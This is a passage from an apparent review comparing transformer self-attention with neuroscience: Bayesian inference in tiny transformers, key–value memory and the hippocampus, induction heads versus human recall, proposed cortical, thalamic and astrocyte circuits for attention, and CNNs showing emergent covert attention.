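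The division of labour is clearer in much smaller models. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 two-layer transformers, each with 4,051 parameters and one attention head per layer. The text consisted of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol, the "parent", stood for plus or minus with equal probability. The two "children" each had the same sign as the parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three sets of symbols the group came from.

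A reader who has seen only the children can infer the parent. At a probability of 0.8, one plus child makes a plus parent four times as likely as a minus one. Two plus children make it 16 times as likely, and children with opposite signs cancel out. In one set of symbols, the researchers never trained the models to predict the parent after both children, to see whether the models would generalize from the other two sets. They largely did, although their errors on these cases were about ten times their average error. These errors were still far below those of a random baseline. The models' predictions were about right after one child but not confident enough after two.

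Only one of the two attention layers affected the predictions, and its weights depended on the tokens' positions, not on which symbols they were. It roughly averaged the two tokens so far, giving each slightly more than half the strength it would have had alone. The information about signs was already in the vectors for the symbols. The researchers found a direction in the network's activity after the averaging that represented its belief about whether the parent was positive, negative or zero.

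However, an average doesn't reflect how many items went into it. Two "plus" children give the same average as one, although they should make the belief stronger. The models' final normalization step corrected this by rescaling each vector to a standard size. A vector that combined two symbols was shorter than one for a single symbol, so the rescaling enlarged it more and strengthened the belief. Division therefore has a statistical role in these transformers, but outside attention.

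Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether the belief drove the predictions by changing it directly and tracking the predictions for both the parent and the unseen second child. If the parent is plus with probability 0.8, and each child matches the parent with probability 0.8, the second child should be plus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two predictions shifted together and approximately followed this rule.

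These models therefore infer the hidden cause of the text, but their attention weights would be the same whichever symbols appeared, so attention makes no inference about which token is relevant. The task created little need for the weights to depend on the symbols, because every symbol in a group matters. Mohammadpour and Franke don't claim that large models work in the same way, but their result shows that a transformer can make Bayesian predictions without its attention weights being the probabilities behind them.

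### Key–value memory in the brain

A third possibility is that self-attention looks things up. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes a kind of memory that stores a key for finding each event and a value that holds its content. Similarly, the entries in a book's index help readers find the page that holds the information they want.

The idea is much older than the transformer. In Kohonen's 1972 model, storing an event strengthens the connections between the neurons that represent its key and those that represent its value. A query then retrieves a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is linear attention, and adding softmax and the usual scaling turns it into self-attention.

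This account gives a reason for using softmax. If queries were always perfect, the best memory would return only the value with the closest key. When queries are noisy, a small error can make this rule retrieve the wrong memory altogether. A plain sum instead blurs similar memories together. Softmax is a compromise that favours the best match without relying on it completely. The account also gives a reason to separate keys from values, since keys should be easy to tell apart, even for similar events, while values should represent the content accurately.

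Gershman and colleagues think that the brain has a similar division, with keys in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is needed for remembering events, and values in the neocortex. They cite several kinds of evidence:

- **Forgetting is often a failure to find things.** Berens and colleagues taught people where words belonged on a circle. As time passed, people could recall fewer of the locations, but the ones they did recall were as precise as before.
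- **The hippocampus helps to find the right memory.** Winocur and colleagues gave rats shocks in one place. A day later, the rats froze with fear only there, but a week later they also froze in a different place. Briefly returning them to the first place made the fear specific again, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus.
- **People can sense a match without its content.** When people can't recall the answer to a question, their feeling of knowing it predicts fairly well whether they will recognize it later. They can also judge whether they know an answer faster than they can give it.

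The feeling of knowing suggests that the brain can use the match between a query and a key without retrieving the value. An ordinary attention head is poorly suited to this, because softmax discards the total that would distinguish weak matches from strong ones. So even if the brain does use keys and values, the evidence doesn't suggest that it uses softmax attention in particular.

Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw speculative. The concept of key–value memory is also very broad. They describe a proof by Irie and colleagues that any linear layer trained in the standard way is equivalent to a key–value memory, with its past inputs as keys and its past errors as values. In one simulation, Gershman and colleagues trained a network without attention to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and then to distinguish T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on digits fell from about 99%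 to 9%. Amplifying the stored traces of the digit training restored the skill without retraining. This is a striking parallel to experiments that revive lost memories in animals, but it shows that a network doesn't need self-attention to be a key–value memory.

### Maps and lists

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) connects transformers to the hippocampus more directly. The paper's transformer predicts the next observation on a walk around a grid. Suppose the walk starts at a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog, and south to a pig. If the next step is west, the transformer should predict the cat, although it has never taken that step before. To do this, it has to learn how directions combine and apply that rule in new surroundings.

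The model differs from a standard transformer in two main ways. Queries and keys depend only on location, while values depend only on what is there, so each head retrieves what was at a given place when the model was last there. The model also updates its code for location after each move, using learned rules instead of a fixed pattern. Some of the learned codes resembled grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fire at regularly spaced locations. The units that compute the softmax resembled the hippocampus's place cells, each of which fires in a particular part of an environment.

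Whittington and colleagues base their case on algebra more than on this resemblance. An existing model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, stores each observation *x* together with a code *g* for where it happened. For one step of retrieval, and leaving out a nonlinear function, they show that recalling what was at the current location amounts to

retrieved observation ∝ sum over past steps of (*g* now · *g* then) × *x* then.

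This is self-attention without the softmax. But the comparison is between the transformer and a model of the hippocampus, so it applies to the brain only as far as that model is right. Whittington and colleagues also note that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, which is a problem for extending the comparison to language. They suggest that short-term memory in the cortex might play the equivalent role in language.

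The comparison between language models and human memory can start from behaviour. Suppose a text contains "cat table" and later "cat" again. An induction head gives a high weight to the word that followed "cat" the first time, which makes the model more likely to predict "table". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares such heads with people recalling a studied list of words in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often the one after it than the one before.

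A well-known model explains human recall with a slowly changing "context", a blend of recent words. Recalling "cat" brings back the context in which it appeared, and that context brings back the words around it. Li and colleagues show that these two steps resemble what two attention heads do in consecutive layers. The first head finds where the current word appeared before, and the second uses that position to find what came next. Transformers can also form induction heads by first marking each word with the word before it, but this method fits the memory model less well.

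The researchers tested real language models on random sequences of tokens repeated twice, and measured how each head's scores varied with distance from the earlier copy of the current token. Across 12 models with up to about 8 billion parameters, the recall model fitted the strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.05 to 0.12. A bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters had an error of about 1.

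The bell curve is an easy model to beat. The recall model was bound to fit some induction heads, because it can produce perfect step-by-step recall as a special case, and that is nearly what defines an induction head. The parameters that fit the heads fell in a similar range to those that fit people, which is more informative. Both heads and people showed some spread to neighbouring words, which helps human recall when a memory is faint.

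Li and colleagues then disabled the 10% of heads that most resembled the recall model and measured how much a long context helped the language models predict ordinary text. In most models, the long context helped less than it did when the same number of random heads were disabled. The researchers acknowledge that other heads may have compensated, and that the disabled heads may have mattered for reasons unrelated to human-like recall.

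### Memory or selective attention

Comparing architectures gives more direct evidence of what attention contributes, because it shows what networks struggle to do without it. Agarwal and colleagues compared a transformer, an LSTM, a plain feedforward network and Mamba, a recurrent network that adjusts what it keeps according to its input. In one of their tasks, the model sees pairs of symbols and then has to recall the partner of a given symbol.

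| Architecture | Pairing task (error in bits) | Hidden-state task (error in bits) | Recall task (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Mamba's lead on the hidden-state task is not very meaningful, because the transformer in the main experiment was about the same size as the one in this comparison and did far better than both models here. On recall, Mamba came close but needed 2.5 times as much training, and the LSTM did no better than guessing. Recurrent networks have the same fixed-size bottleneck as linear attention, whereas a standard transformer keeps a key and a value for every token and can select the relevant ones after the question arrives.

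For a language model processing or generating text, then, memory is a better biological counterpart to self-attention than the selective attention in Posner's experiments. The model draws on past tokens, and self-attention adds the ability to retrieve them by content, compared with other architectures. This comparison does not depend on the hippocampus computing a softmax.

Attention and memory retrieval can overlap, because people can attend to things in memory, as they do in retro-cueing experiments. On Wu's account, retrieval by an attention head might therefore count as both. The memory account fits image transformers less well, because their tokens are patches of a single picture, all available at once, and attention relates parts of the present scene to each other.

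### Whether a component has its own purpose

Training gives a goal only to the network as a whole, although this comparison has so far treated self-attention as something that could have a purpose. Ku and colleagues place the whole network's goal at a language model's computational level and list induction heads under implementation. On that view, it is a mistake to ask what problem a head solves, because that applies a computational-level question to part of the implementation.

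This seems too strict. The neural integrator that helps control the eyes is only one part of a brain, yet it has its own computational theory. Its function makes sense because of what it contributes to the rest of the system, even though the animal's survival depends on much more than eye position. An induction head can be explained in the same way. It finds what followed the current token the last time that token appeared, which is useful because texts repeat names, phrases and patterns, so what followed before is likely to follow again. This repetition is a fact about the world the model has to predict, as Marr required, and it explains the head better than it explains the network as a whole.

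The explanation applies to the trained head, though, not to the self-attention equation. The same equation describes heads that find duplicates of the current token, heads that put most of their weight on the first token when nothing matches, and the layer in Mohammadpour and Franke's models that averages whatever it receives. The first attention layer did this averaging in 31 of those 45 models, and the second did it in the other 14. The remaining layer in each model had the same equation and training objective but contributed almost nothing.

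## Neural circuits proposed for self-attention

A brain could use self-attention only if neurons, perhaps with help from other cells, can compute it. Several groups have designed circuits that might do this. These designs show at most that neural tissue could compute self-attention. To show that a brain does, researchers would have to find the proposed components in it and confirm a prediction that the designers did not build in.

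### What makes self-attention hard for neurons

A synapse multiplies the signal that reaches it by its own strength, which learning sets in advance. Self-attention also has to multiply signals by other signals, because queries, keys and values all depend on the current text. A neuron that only adds up its inputs can't do this second kind of multiplication, which *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) describes as the outputs of some networks determining the weights of others.

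Another problem is that models based on the hippocampus compare one query at a time with a largely fixed set of stored keys, as Ellwood (2024) points out in *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention*. A transformer has as many queries as keys and computes all of them afresh for each text.

Softmax then exponentiates every score and, for each query, sums the results over all tokens. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, call such operations "fundamentally nonlocal in time and space". A synapse can respond only to what happens near it at about that moment, but the sum includes tokens that other cells represent or that arrived earlier.

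The last difficulty is that a transformer applies the same query, key and value matrices to every token. A computer can store each matrix once and reuse it, but if a brain handles tokens side by side in different patches of tissue, each patch needs its own copy of the synapses. If a bundle of axons carries a key to a hundred patches, the synapses in all hundred must be nearly identical, or each patch will compare its query with a differently distorted key. Ellwood notes that keeping them identical would require learning rules that nobody has found in the brain.

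### A circuit of cortex and thalamus

Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, offer the most complete wiring diagram, built from pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Each pyramidal cell receives input through branches called dendrites. Its basal dendrites spread out near the cell body, and its apical dendrite extends towards layer 1, the outermost of the cortex's six layers. In 2004 Larkum, Senn and Lüscher found that input to the apical dendrite of a layer 5 pyramidal cell multiplies the cell's response to its other input. The circuit can use this effect to multiply two signals.

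The basic unit is a microcolumn, a narrow vertical group of cells that handles one key and one query:

1. Each pyramidal cell in layer 2/3 receives one entry of the key at its apical dendrite and the corresponding entry of the query at its basal dendrites. It fires in proportion to their product.
2. Inhibitory neurons divide this activity by the total for all the keys that the query is being compared with.
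3. All the layer 2/3 cells in the microcolumn send their output to the apical dendrites of a group of layer 5 cells. The sum that arrives there is the attention weight.
4. Each of these layer 5 cells receives one entry of the value at its basal dendrites and multiplies it by the weight.
5. A second group of layer 5 cells adds up the results from many microcolumns.

In the earlier example, the query for "she" was (2, 0, 2, 0) and the key for "Mary" was (1, 0, 1, 0). Before the division, the four layer 2/3 cells in the microcolumn for "Mary" therefore have activities of 2, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to 4. The activities add up to 2 in the microcolumn for "said" and 0 in the one for "she". Dividing each sum by the total of 6 gives weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the output is (6.7, 3.3), compared with (7.1, 2.9) using softmax.

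These three microcolumns form the macrocolumn for "she". "Mary" and "said" each have their own query and need their own macrocolumn, so three tokens require nine microcolumns and *n* tokens require *n*².

Granier and Senn use linear attention because softmax would require the exponential of each complete dot product. In their circuit, the dot product first exists as summed input to the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells, so to compute the normalizing total, inhibitory neurons would have to pool signals inside dendrites instead of the firing of cells. In the linear version, a function makes the entries of keys and queries positive before the cells multiply them, and the total is then the summed activity of layer 2/3.

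This substitution changes how selective the circuit can be. If the function only sets negative entries to zero, doubling the query leaves the weights unchanged, whereas with softmax it would make them more uneven. So the circuit is a candidate implementation of the linear attention layers in some current models, but not of standard self-attention.

Granier and Senn use the thalamus to model several attention heads. One thalamic nucleus holds the tokens and sends them in parallel to several cortical areas, each of which acts as one head. A second nucleus sums the areas' outputs.

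### How well the anatomy fits

In this design, a query goes to a single macrocolumn, while a key and its value go to every macrocolumn. The fibres that carry queries into the cortex should therefore be dense and focused, and those that carry keys and values should spread widely. The thalamus sends two such kinds of fibre to the cortex. "Core" fibres are dense and end mainly in layer 4 and the lower part of layer 3, where they could carry queries. "Matrix" fibres are more diffuse and end mainly in layers 1 and 5a, where they could carry keys and values.

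Granier and Senn cite other findings consistent with the circuit. Quiquempoix and colleagues showed in 2018 that layer 2/3 cells control the gain of deep cells. Connections between the two groups of layer 5 cells run in one direction, from those that would compute the weighted values to those that would add them up. The cells that would add them up also tend not to drive the thalamic nuclei that supply their own area, which is necessary for a pathway from one nucleus to another. Researchers had made these observations for other reasons, and Granier and Senn knew of them when they assigned the roles, so the findings constrain the design but do not test it.

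The most specific comparison uses the barrel cortex, which processes touch from a rodent's whiskers. If each cortical area is an attention head, it should have as many macrocolumns as each macrocolumn has microcolumns. The barrel cortex has about 33 barrels, each about 200 micrometres across, and Granier and Senn estimate that about 33 microcolumns with a diameter of 30 micrometres fit into one barrel. Each microcolumn has about 100 neurons, with about a third in layer 2/3 and a third in layer 5, enough for keys, queries and values with 33 entries. One head would then have 33 × 33 × 100, or about 100,000 neurons, so a mouse cortex of about 10 million neurons could hold about 100 heads.

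The second figure of 33 depends on the square of a rough diameter, so its match with the first is less impressive than it looks. With the same packing, a barrel would hold about 48 microcolumns if they were 25 micrometres across and about 19 if they were 40 micrometres across. The estimate for the whole cortex also assumes that other areas resemble the barrel cortex.

The *n*² scaling is a more serious limit. A head for 33 tokens is feasible, but one for 1,000 tokens would need a million microcolumns and 100 million neurons, ten times as many as in the mouse cortex. Granier and Senn acknowledge this problem. The fixed-size matrix of linear attention could avoid it, but that would be a different circuit from the one they propose.

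### How the circuit would learn

Even with the right wiring, the circuit would need a way to learn its synaptic weights. Granier and Senn derive the exact weight changes that would reduce the circuit's errors and check the formulas numerically. The changes for queries and keys would be hard to implement at a synapse, because the division makes each change depend on every other token.

Two simplifications help. If the circuit leaves out the division and each microcolumn has its own weights, the change in a synapse that produces a key becomes

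input activity × query activity × (value · error signal).

The query activity here also includes a factor for how sensitive the cell's response is to the key. This resembles known forms of plasticity, in which a synapse changes according to the activity on both sides of it. But Gao and colleagues found that the division was the critical part of softmax in their language model, and using separate weights means giving up the shared matrices of a transformer. Granier and Senn leave open whether a network could still perform well with these changes. The rule also needs an error signal to reach the right dendrites, and they don't specify how it would get there.

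Another problem is that the circuit needs all the tokens at once, but the words of a sentence arrive one after another, so something has to hold the earlier ones. Granier and Senn suggest that waves of activity travelling through the thalamus could do this. They also leave out the small network that processes each token after attention.

A conference abstract by Granier, Babu Kumar and colleagues (2025), *Implementation of a Cortico-Thalamic Transformer for understanding Language Processing*, describes a step towards a working model. A simulation that processes language would show that the wiring is sufficient, but recordings would still be needed to show that cortex uses it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, a 2026 paper about language models, already cites work by Babu and colleagues as evidence that cortical areas compute much as attention layers do. Granier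 and Senn are more careful, and say they do not claim that the brain implements transformers as such.

### A transformer block in one column

König and Negrello place all of self-attention at a smaller scale. Their unit is the hypercolumn, a patch of cortex that in V1 handles one small region of the visual field. In their mapping, a hypercolumn's pattern of activity at a given moment is a token, and the wiring between the hypercolumn's layers is a transformer block that updates that token. The table compares this mapping with the cortex–thalamus circuit.

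| Part of the transformer | Cortex–thalamus circuit (2025) | Single-column circuit (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Activity pattern in a thalamic nucleus | Activity pattern of one hypercolumn |
| Query | Core fibres to basal dendrites in layer 2/3 | Feedback from higher areas to layer 1 |
| Key | Matrix fibres to layer 1 | Horizontal connections in layers 2/3 and 5 |
| Value | Matrix fibres to basal dendrites in layer 5 | Pathway from layer 4 to layer 2/3 |
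| Normalization | Division by summed layer 2/3 activity | Local inhibition that roughly approximates softmax |
| Attention head | A cortical area | A group of neurons within a column |

König and Negrello present this as a hypothesis about the order of operations, not as an exact circuit. Queries and keys must first produce a match, inhibition must then make the matches compete, and the result may control the values only after that competition. They drop most other requirements. The cortex need not compute an explicit table of attention weights, its heads may overlap, and its tokens can vary continuously rather than come from a fixed vocabulary. A column can also revise its output over several cycles using the same synapses.

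They even allow early sensory areas to skip much of the comparison. Edges in natural scenes tend to continue in the same direction, so the cortex could learn which columns usually belong together and encode this in its horizontal connections. König and colleagues found in 2004 that the statistics of orientations in natural videos closely match the layout of such connections in V1. That finding supports learned wiring, but if the wiring fixes which columns influence each other, queries and keys determine less.

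The mapping also leaves unclear how content moves. In a transformer, a token's new vector includes values from other tokens. In the mapping, a column's values come from its own layer 4, and the horizontal connections from its neighbours carry keys. A circuit built exactly that way would change the strength of a column's own input, as attentional gain does, without adding anything from other columns. But König and Negrello also say that horizontal connections give a column access to its neighbours' states. Those connections would then have to carry values as well as keys, and the mapping doesn't specify how a column would separate the two.

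Their feedback query comes from a higher area, much as the query in Bahdanau's translation system came from a separate decoder. Many columns can share this query, which needs only *n* comparisons, so the circuit requires less computation than self-attention.

König and Negrello's predictions are more definite than their mapping. Changes in context should affect layers 2/3 and 5 more than layer 4. Neurons in one column that respond alike to simple stimuli should diverge when the scene or task becomes complex, because they belong to different heads. Signs of a match should appear in the dendrites first, followed by the inhibition and then by any change in how strongly values pass through. König and Negrello say that finding no divergence, no difference between layers and no separate channels for routing would seriously challenge their account. They report no new data. Many theories of feedback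 would also predict stronger effects of context outside layer 4, so the order of events in the third prediction would be a better test of their account.

### Keys or queries in layer 1

Layer 1 receives keys in the cortex–thalamus circuit but queries in the single-column circuit. The two proposals conflict because they make claims about the same fibres. Granier and Senn extend their scheme to connections between cortical areas, where feedback to layer 1 helps to form keys. In König and Negrello's proposal, that feedback carries queries. König and Negrello discuss Granier and Senn's proposal, but describe the difference as one of scale, based on where each proposal places the attention heads.

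Existing evidence doesn't settle whether feedback carries keys or queries. Granier and Senn cite a 2023 experiment by Debes and Dragoi in which suppressing feedback to visual cortex abolished the effect of attention there. But attention needs both keys and queries, so losing either would have that effect. Fibres that spread widely through layer 1 also fit both accounts, since a key has to reach every macrocolumn and a shared query has to reach many columns.

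An experimenter could test whether the fibres that end in layer 1 carry queries or keys by recording from those above a group of microcolumns that inhibit one another. The candidates that compete for a place in one output are all compared with the same query, but each has its own key. If the fibres carry keys, their signals should therefore differ from one microcolumn to the next, and the same set of signals should recur in other groups. If they carry a query, the signals should be alike throughout the group. Recording from the cells that compute the match wouldn't settle the question, because q · k equals k · q, so a cell that multiplies its apical and basal inputs behaves the same way whichever of them is the query.

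Weakening one of these signals at its origin would provide a second test. Suppose that outputs A and B both draw on sources 1 and 2, with products of 2 and 1 for A and 1 and 2 for B. With linear attention, the weights change as follows:

| | Weights in output A | Weights in output B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Key of source 1 halved | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
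| Query of A halved | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.67 |

Weakening a key reduces one source's influence on every output. Halving a query halves all its products, and the division cancels the change. With softmax, A's weights would become more equal, but neither source would lose influence on every output. The experimenter would have to weaken every fibre carrying one signal by the same amount, without affecting the other signals. This would be difficult, but silencing the whole of layer 1 can't distinguish the two accounts.

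König and Negrello propose a behavioural test that could also help. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, and are told only whether each choice is right, so they have to work out when the rule has changed. The cards stay the same, so only the selection changes. If feedback connections carry the query, disrupting them should make it harder to switch to a new rule. Disrupting the horizontal connections that carry keys should instead make it harder to match cards, even for someone who still knows the rule. If layer 1 carries keys, as Granier and Senn suppose, disrupting the feedback connections should also impair matching rather than switching.

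### Matching spike trains

Ellwood avoids the problem of copied weights by representing each query or key as the timing of spikes in one axon. Weak and strong synapses receive the same sequence of spikes, so one axon can deliver the same key to many neurons. In the two cortical schemes, a vector is instead a set of firing rates in many cells, so every synapse can distort it.

The comparison happens in two phases. In the match phase, input to a pyramidal cell's basal dendrites makes it fire a pattern of spikes, which is the query. These spikes also travel back into the apical dendrite, where about 150 axons deliver their keys. Calcium enters each synapse through receptors that open only when a signal from the axon coincides with a spike from the cell body, so the amount of calcium measures how well that axon's key matches the query. In the control phase, the synapses with the most calcium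 briefly become much stronger. Their axons, which now send values instead of keys, can make the cell fire in time with them.

Ellwood tested this in a detailed simulation of one neuron with 1,500 synapses. After a few outliers were removed, a blurred version of the dot product between the two spike trains explained 81% of the variation in the calcium signal. Ellwood then set the threshold high enough that all 149 non-matching axons stayed below it in 90% of trials. The matching axon crossed it in 45% of trials when the match phase lasted half a second, 82% at one second and 98% at two.

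The mechanism selects with a threshold instead of softmax, so sometimes nothing matches and sometimes several values add together. It is also slow. The neurons that Chelazzi recorded settled a competition between two pictures within 200 milliseconds, less than half the length of the shortest match phase. The mechanism also doesn't scale to thousands of independent axons, because the chance that at least one matches by accident rises with the number of axons.

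Two parts of the proposal are well established: spikes that travel back into dendrites, and receptors that detect coincidences. But the control phase also needs a synapse to become eight times stronger within about a second because its activity matched the cell's, and Ellwood knows of no evidence for this. Experimenters have seen short-lived increases of that size, but they appear to arise on the axon's side of the synapse, where information about the match isn't available. Ellwood suggests a few alternative mechanisms, such as weakening all the synapses that don't match, but doesn't settle on one.

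Ellwood's model, like Granier and Senn's, has keys arrive at the apical dendrites and queries at the basal dendrites. This agreement isn't evidence about layer 1, because it comes from how Ellwood's model uses spikes from the cell body, not from recordings of what the fibres carry.

### Astrocytes as the source of normalization

Astrocytes are star-shaped cells that researchers long regarded as support cells for neurons. One human astrocyte can contact between 270,000 and 2 million synapses. When these synapses are active, calcium rises in the astrocyte, which can then strengthen or weaken them. Kozachkov and colleagues proposed that a cell with so many contacts could supply the sum that softmax divides by.

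Their network handles tokens one at a time, in two phases. In the writing phase, each token's value and key change the synapses between two layers of neurons. The synapses accumulate a matrix H, while the connections from neurons to the astrocyte accumulate a vector g:

H = sum of v<sub>j</sub>φ(k<sub>j</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

g = sum of φ(k<sub>j</sub>)

Here φ is the response of the neurons in the first of those layers. In the reading phase, a query passes through the same neurons. The astrocyte's calcium settles in proportion to g · φ(q), and the astrocyte divides the strength of every synapse by that amount. Apart from the token's original vector, which the network adds back as a transformer does, the output is

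Hφ(q) / (g · φ(q)).

If φ leaves the vectors in the "Mary said she" example unchanged, Hφ(q) is (40, 20) and g · φ(q) is 6, so the output is again (6.7, 3.3). The astrocyte network computes the same linear attention as the cortex–thalamus circuit, but spreads the computation over time instead of space. It needs only one set of synapses, so it doesn't need *n*² microcolumns or copied weights.

The circuit can also approximate softmax, because with enough randomly connected neurons that have suitable responses, φ(k) · φ(q) approximates the exponential of k · q. Kozachkov and colleagues prove the equivalence first for a simplified transformer that uses the same matrix for queries and keys, then extend it to the general case.

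Biological evidence supports individual components of the astrocyte network better than the complete network. Astrocytes surround up to 60% of synapses in the hippocampus, and researchers have observed them scaling excitatory synapses by a common factor in the hypothalamus. The network also requires synapses that store each token immediately, a signal that switches between writing and reading, and calcium that averages out across the astrocyte for every query. Calcium waves between astrocytes travel at a few tens of micrometres per second. If the averaging relied on such waves, crossing 100 micrometres at 30 micrometres per second would take more than three seconds, far too long for a single word. Kozachkov and colleagues also derive a version without astrocytes and say experiments should decide between the two. König and Negrello point out that the astrocyte version implies that disrupting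 astrocytes should directly impair normalization.

Later models apply the idea to associative memory, in which a network recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (2025), by Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, describes a network that approximates self-attention in one of its settings. Vivet and Arenas (2026), in *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics*, give each stored pattern an astrocytic gain, *p*. The gains always sum to one, and a gain grows when its pattern has a higher value of

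f − T log p

than the average. Here *f* measures how well the pattern matches the network's current state, and T sets how evenly the gains spread. The gains stop changing when this quantity is the same for every pattern, which happens when each *p* is proportional to exp(f / T). This is softmax. If T is 0.1 and two patterns have matches of 0.3 and 0.1, their gains settle at 0.88 and 0.12.

Vivet and Arenas call the result emergent because no part of the network calculates a softmax. But they get the exponential by assuming that the gains sum to one and by choosing the log p term. They describe the gains as a summary of several biological processes, not something an experimenter could measure directly. In simulations of 20 neurons with up to 200 stored patterns, their network made fewer errors on average than either a classical memory network or the 2025 model.

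When the neurons settled much faster than the gains, the network converged on a wrong memory before the astrocytes could redirect it, and the gains then reinforced the error. This may be the case closest to biology, because neurons signal in milliseconds and astrocytes usually signal much more slowly.

### Keeping the roles and changing the mathematics

All these proposals try to compute something close to the attention equation. In *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads*, Garavaglia and Giunti instead keep the functional architecture of an attention head, meaning which signals control which others, and let the brain use different mathematics. They use "multiplicative" and "Softmax" as names for roles, so a neural circuit can fill the multiplicative role without multiplying.

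In a transformer, keys determine what happens to a query, and values determine what happens to the resulting weights. In one proposal for how neurons could do this, inhibitory neurons would play the role of keys by contacting the axon endings of the cells carrying the query and adjusting how much transmitter those endings release. The role of values would go to cells whose activity makes a nearby dendrite grow a new spine, the small outgrowth on which a synapse can form. An axon carrying the weights could then connect there.

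Both mechanisms exist, but it is doubtful that they could do these jobs. Inhibition at an axon ending reduces transmission, so a more active key cell would weaken the query signal, whereas a matching key should strengthen it. Something else in the circuit would have to reverse the effect. New spines can form quickly after local stimulation in developing cortex, but a listener would need working synapses within the time it takes to understand a word. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* lists this timing as an open question, along with whether the language areas have the required organization. It also proposes no circuit for Softmax, so its design lacks the competition between tokens that is the main focus of the other proposals.

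Garavaglia and Giunti map the whole transformer onto the brain's language areas, with the attention heads of every layer in the temporal areas and all the other operations in the frontal ones. Each layer's heads send their output to the frontal areas, and each layer except the last sends its result back. In a standard transformer with N layers, where the heads' combined output is as long as a token's vector, the ratio of channels running to the frontal areas to channels running back is N to N − 1. They therefore suggest, in the paper's most concrete prediction, that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking the two regions, may have more fibres running from temporal to frontal areas than back.

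This prediction is testable, but the expected difference is small unless the brain has very few "layers". The original transformer had six, which would mean 20% more fibres in the forward direction. With 60 layers, the excess would be under 2%. Swapping which region has the attention heads would reverse the direction of the excess. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* reports no fibre counts. An excess of forward fibres would be only weak support for this division of labour between the regions, because it could have many causes. An excess of backward fibres would count against it, but groups of pyramidal cells could still act as attention heads elsewhere.

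## Attention effects in a network with no attention mechanism

Granier and Senn, like most researchers who have proposed how neurons might implement self-attention, started from an equation and looked for neurons that could compute it. Miguel Eckstein's group at UC Santa Barbara started from behaviour instead. They took networks with no attention operation, trained them on tasks that psychologists use to study attention, and found much the same effects that people show.

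### Three classic tasks

Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024), in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by applying the same small learned filters at every location. In a feedforward network, signals pass from the image to the output without any feedback. Training had a single aim, which was to detect a target as accurately as possible. There were three tasks:

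- **Cueing.** A faint tilted line may appear on the left or right of a noisy image, and a box marks one side. In the standard version, 40% of images have a target inside the box, 10% have one on the other side, and 50% have no target.
- **Visual search.** The target appears among a varying number of distractors.
- **Contextual cueing.** Some arrangements of distractors recur, and a familiar arrangement predicts where the target will be.

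Each cue was a box in the same image as the possible target, and nobody told the network what the box meant. The network still learned to detect targets better inside the box. It also did worse when there were more distractors and better when their arrangement was familiar.

Srivastava and colleagues compared these effects with those of people and of an ideal observer. The ideal observer is given the statistics of the task, such as the 80% cue validity, while the network had to learn them from examples. The network's cueing and context effects were similar in size to the ideal observer's. *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a thesis on the same research, used data from 18 people for each task and found that the CNNs fitted the data better than the ideal observer did. The effects also appeared with arrows instead of boxes, and with cues that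 the network had not seen in training.

If cueing effects came from rationing a limited resource, they should vary with the amount of that resource, but shrinking the network did not change them. This is fairly strong evidence that the effects don't require limited capacity, although even a small CNN may have plenty of capacity for a task with two locations.

Extra distractors can make search less accurate without using up a limited resource. If an observer mistakes each distractor for a target 5% of the time, it will make at least one such mistake in about 10% of displays with two distractors and 34% of displays with eight. Soni, Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models of Covert Attention*, found that adding distractors hurt CNNs about as much as it hurt models with unlimited capacity, and less than it hurt models with a capacity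 limit. If people lose more accuracy than the CNN in a search, that would therefore still be a reason to suspect that their capacity is limited.

For these tasks, the case for a correspondence at Marr's computational level is good. The experimenters defined the correct answers, so they know what function the network should compute. They also know why it should give the box extra weight, since they put 80% of the targets there. Unlike in many tests of language models, the network was trained on the task used in the experiment, though the people's visual systems were shaped by everything else they do.

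The result also matters for tests of transformers. If a transformer detects cued targets better than uncued ones, its self-attention may not be the reason, because a network without self-attention can do the same.

### How the cue changes the network's response

In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein looked for the mechanism behind the cueing effect by examining every unit in ten CNNs trained on the cueing task. Each network had about 180,000 units, or 1.8 million in total, whereas a physiologist can record from perhaps thousands of neurons in a brain.

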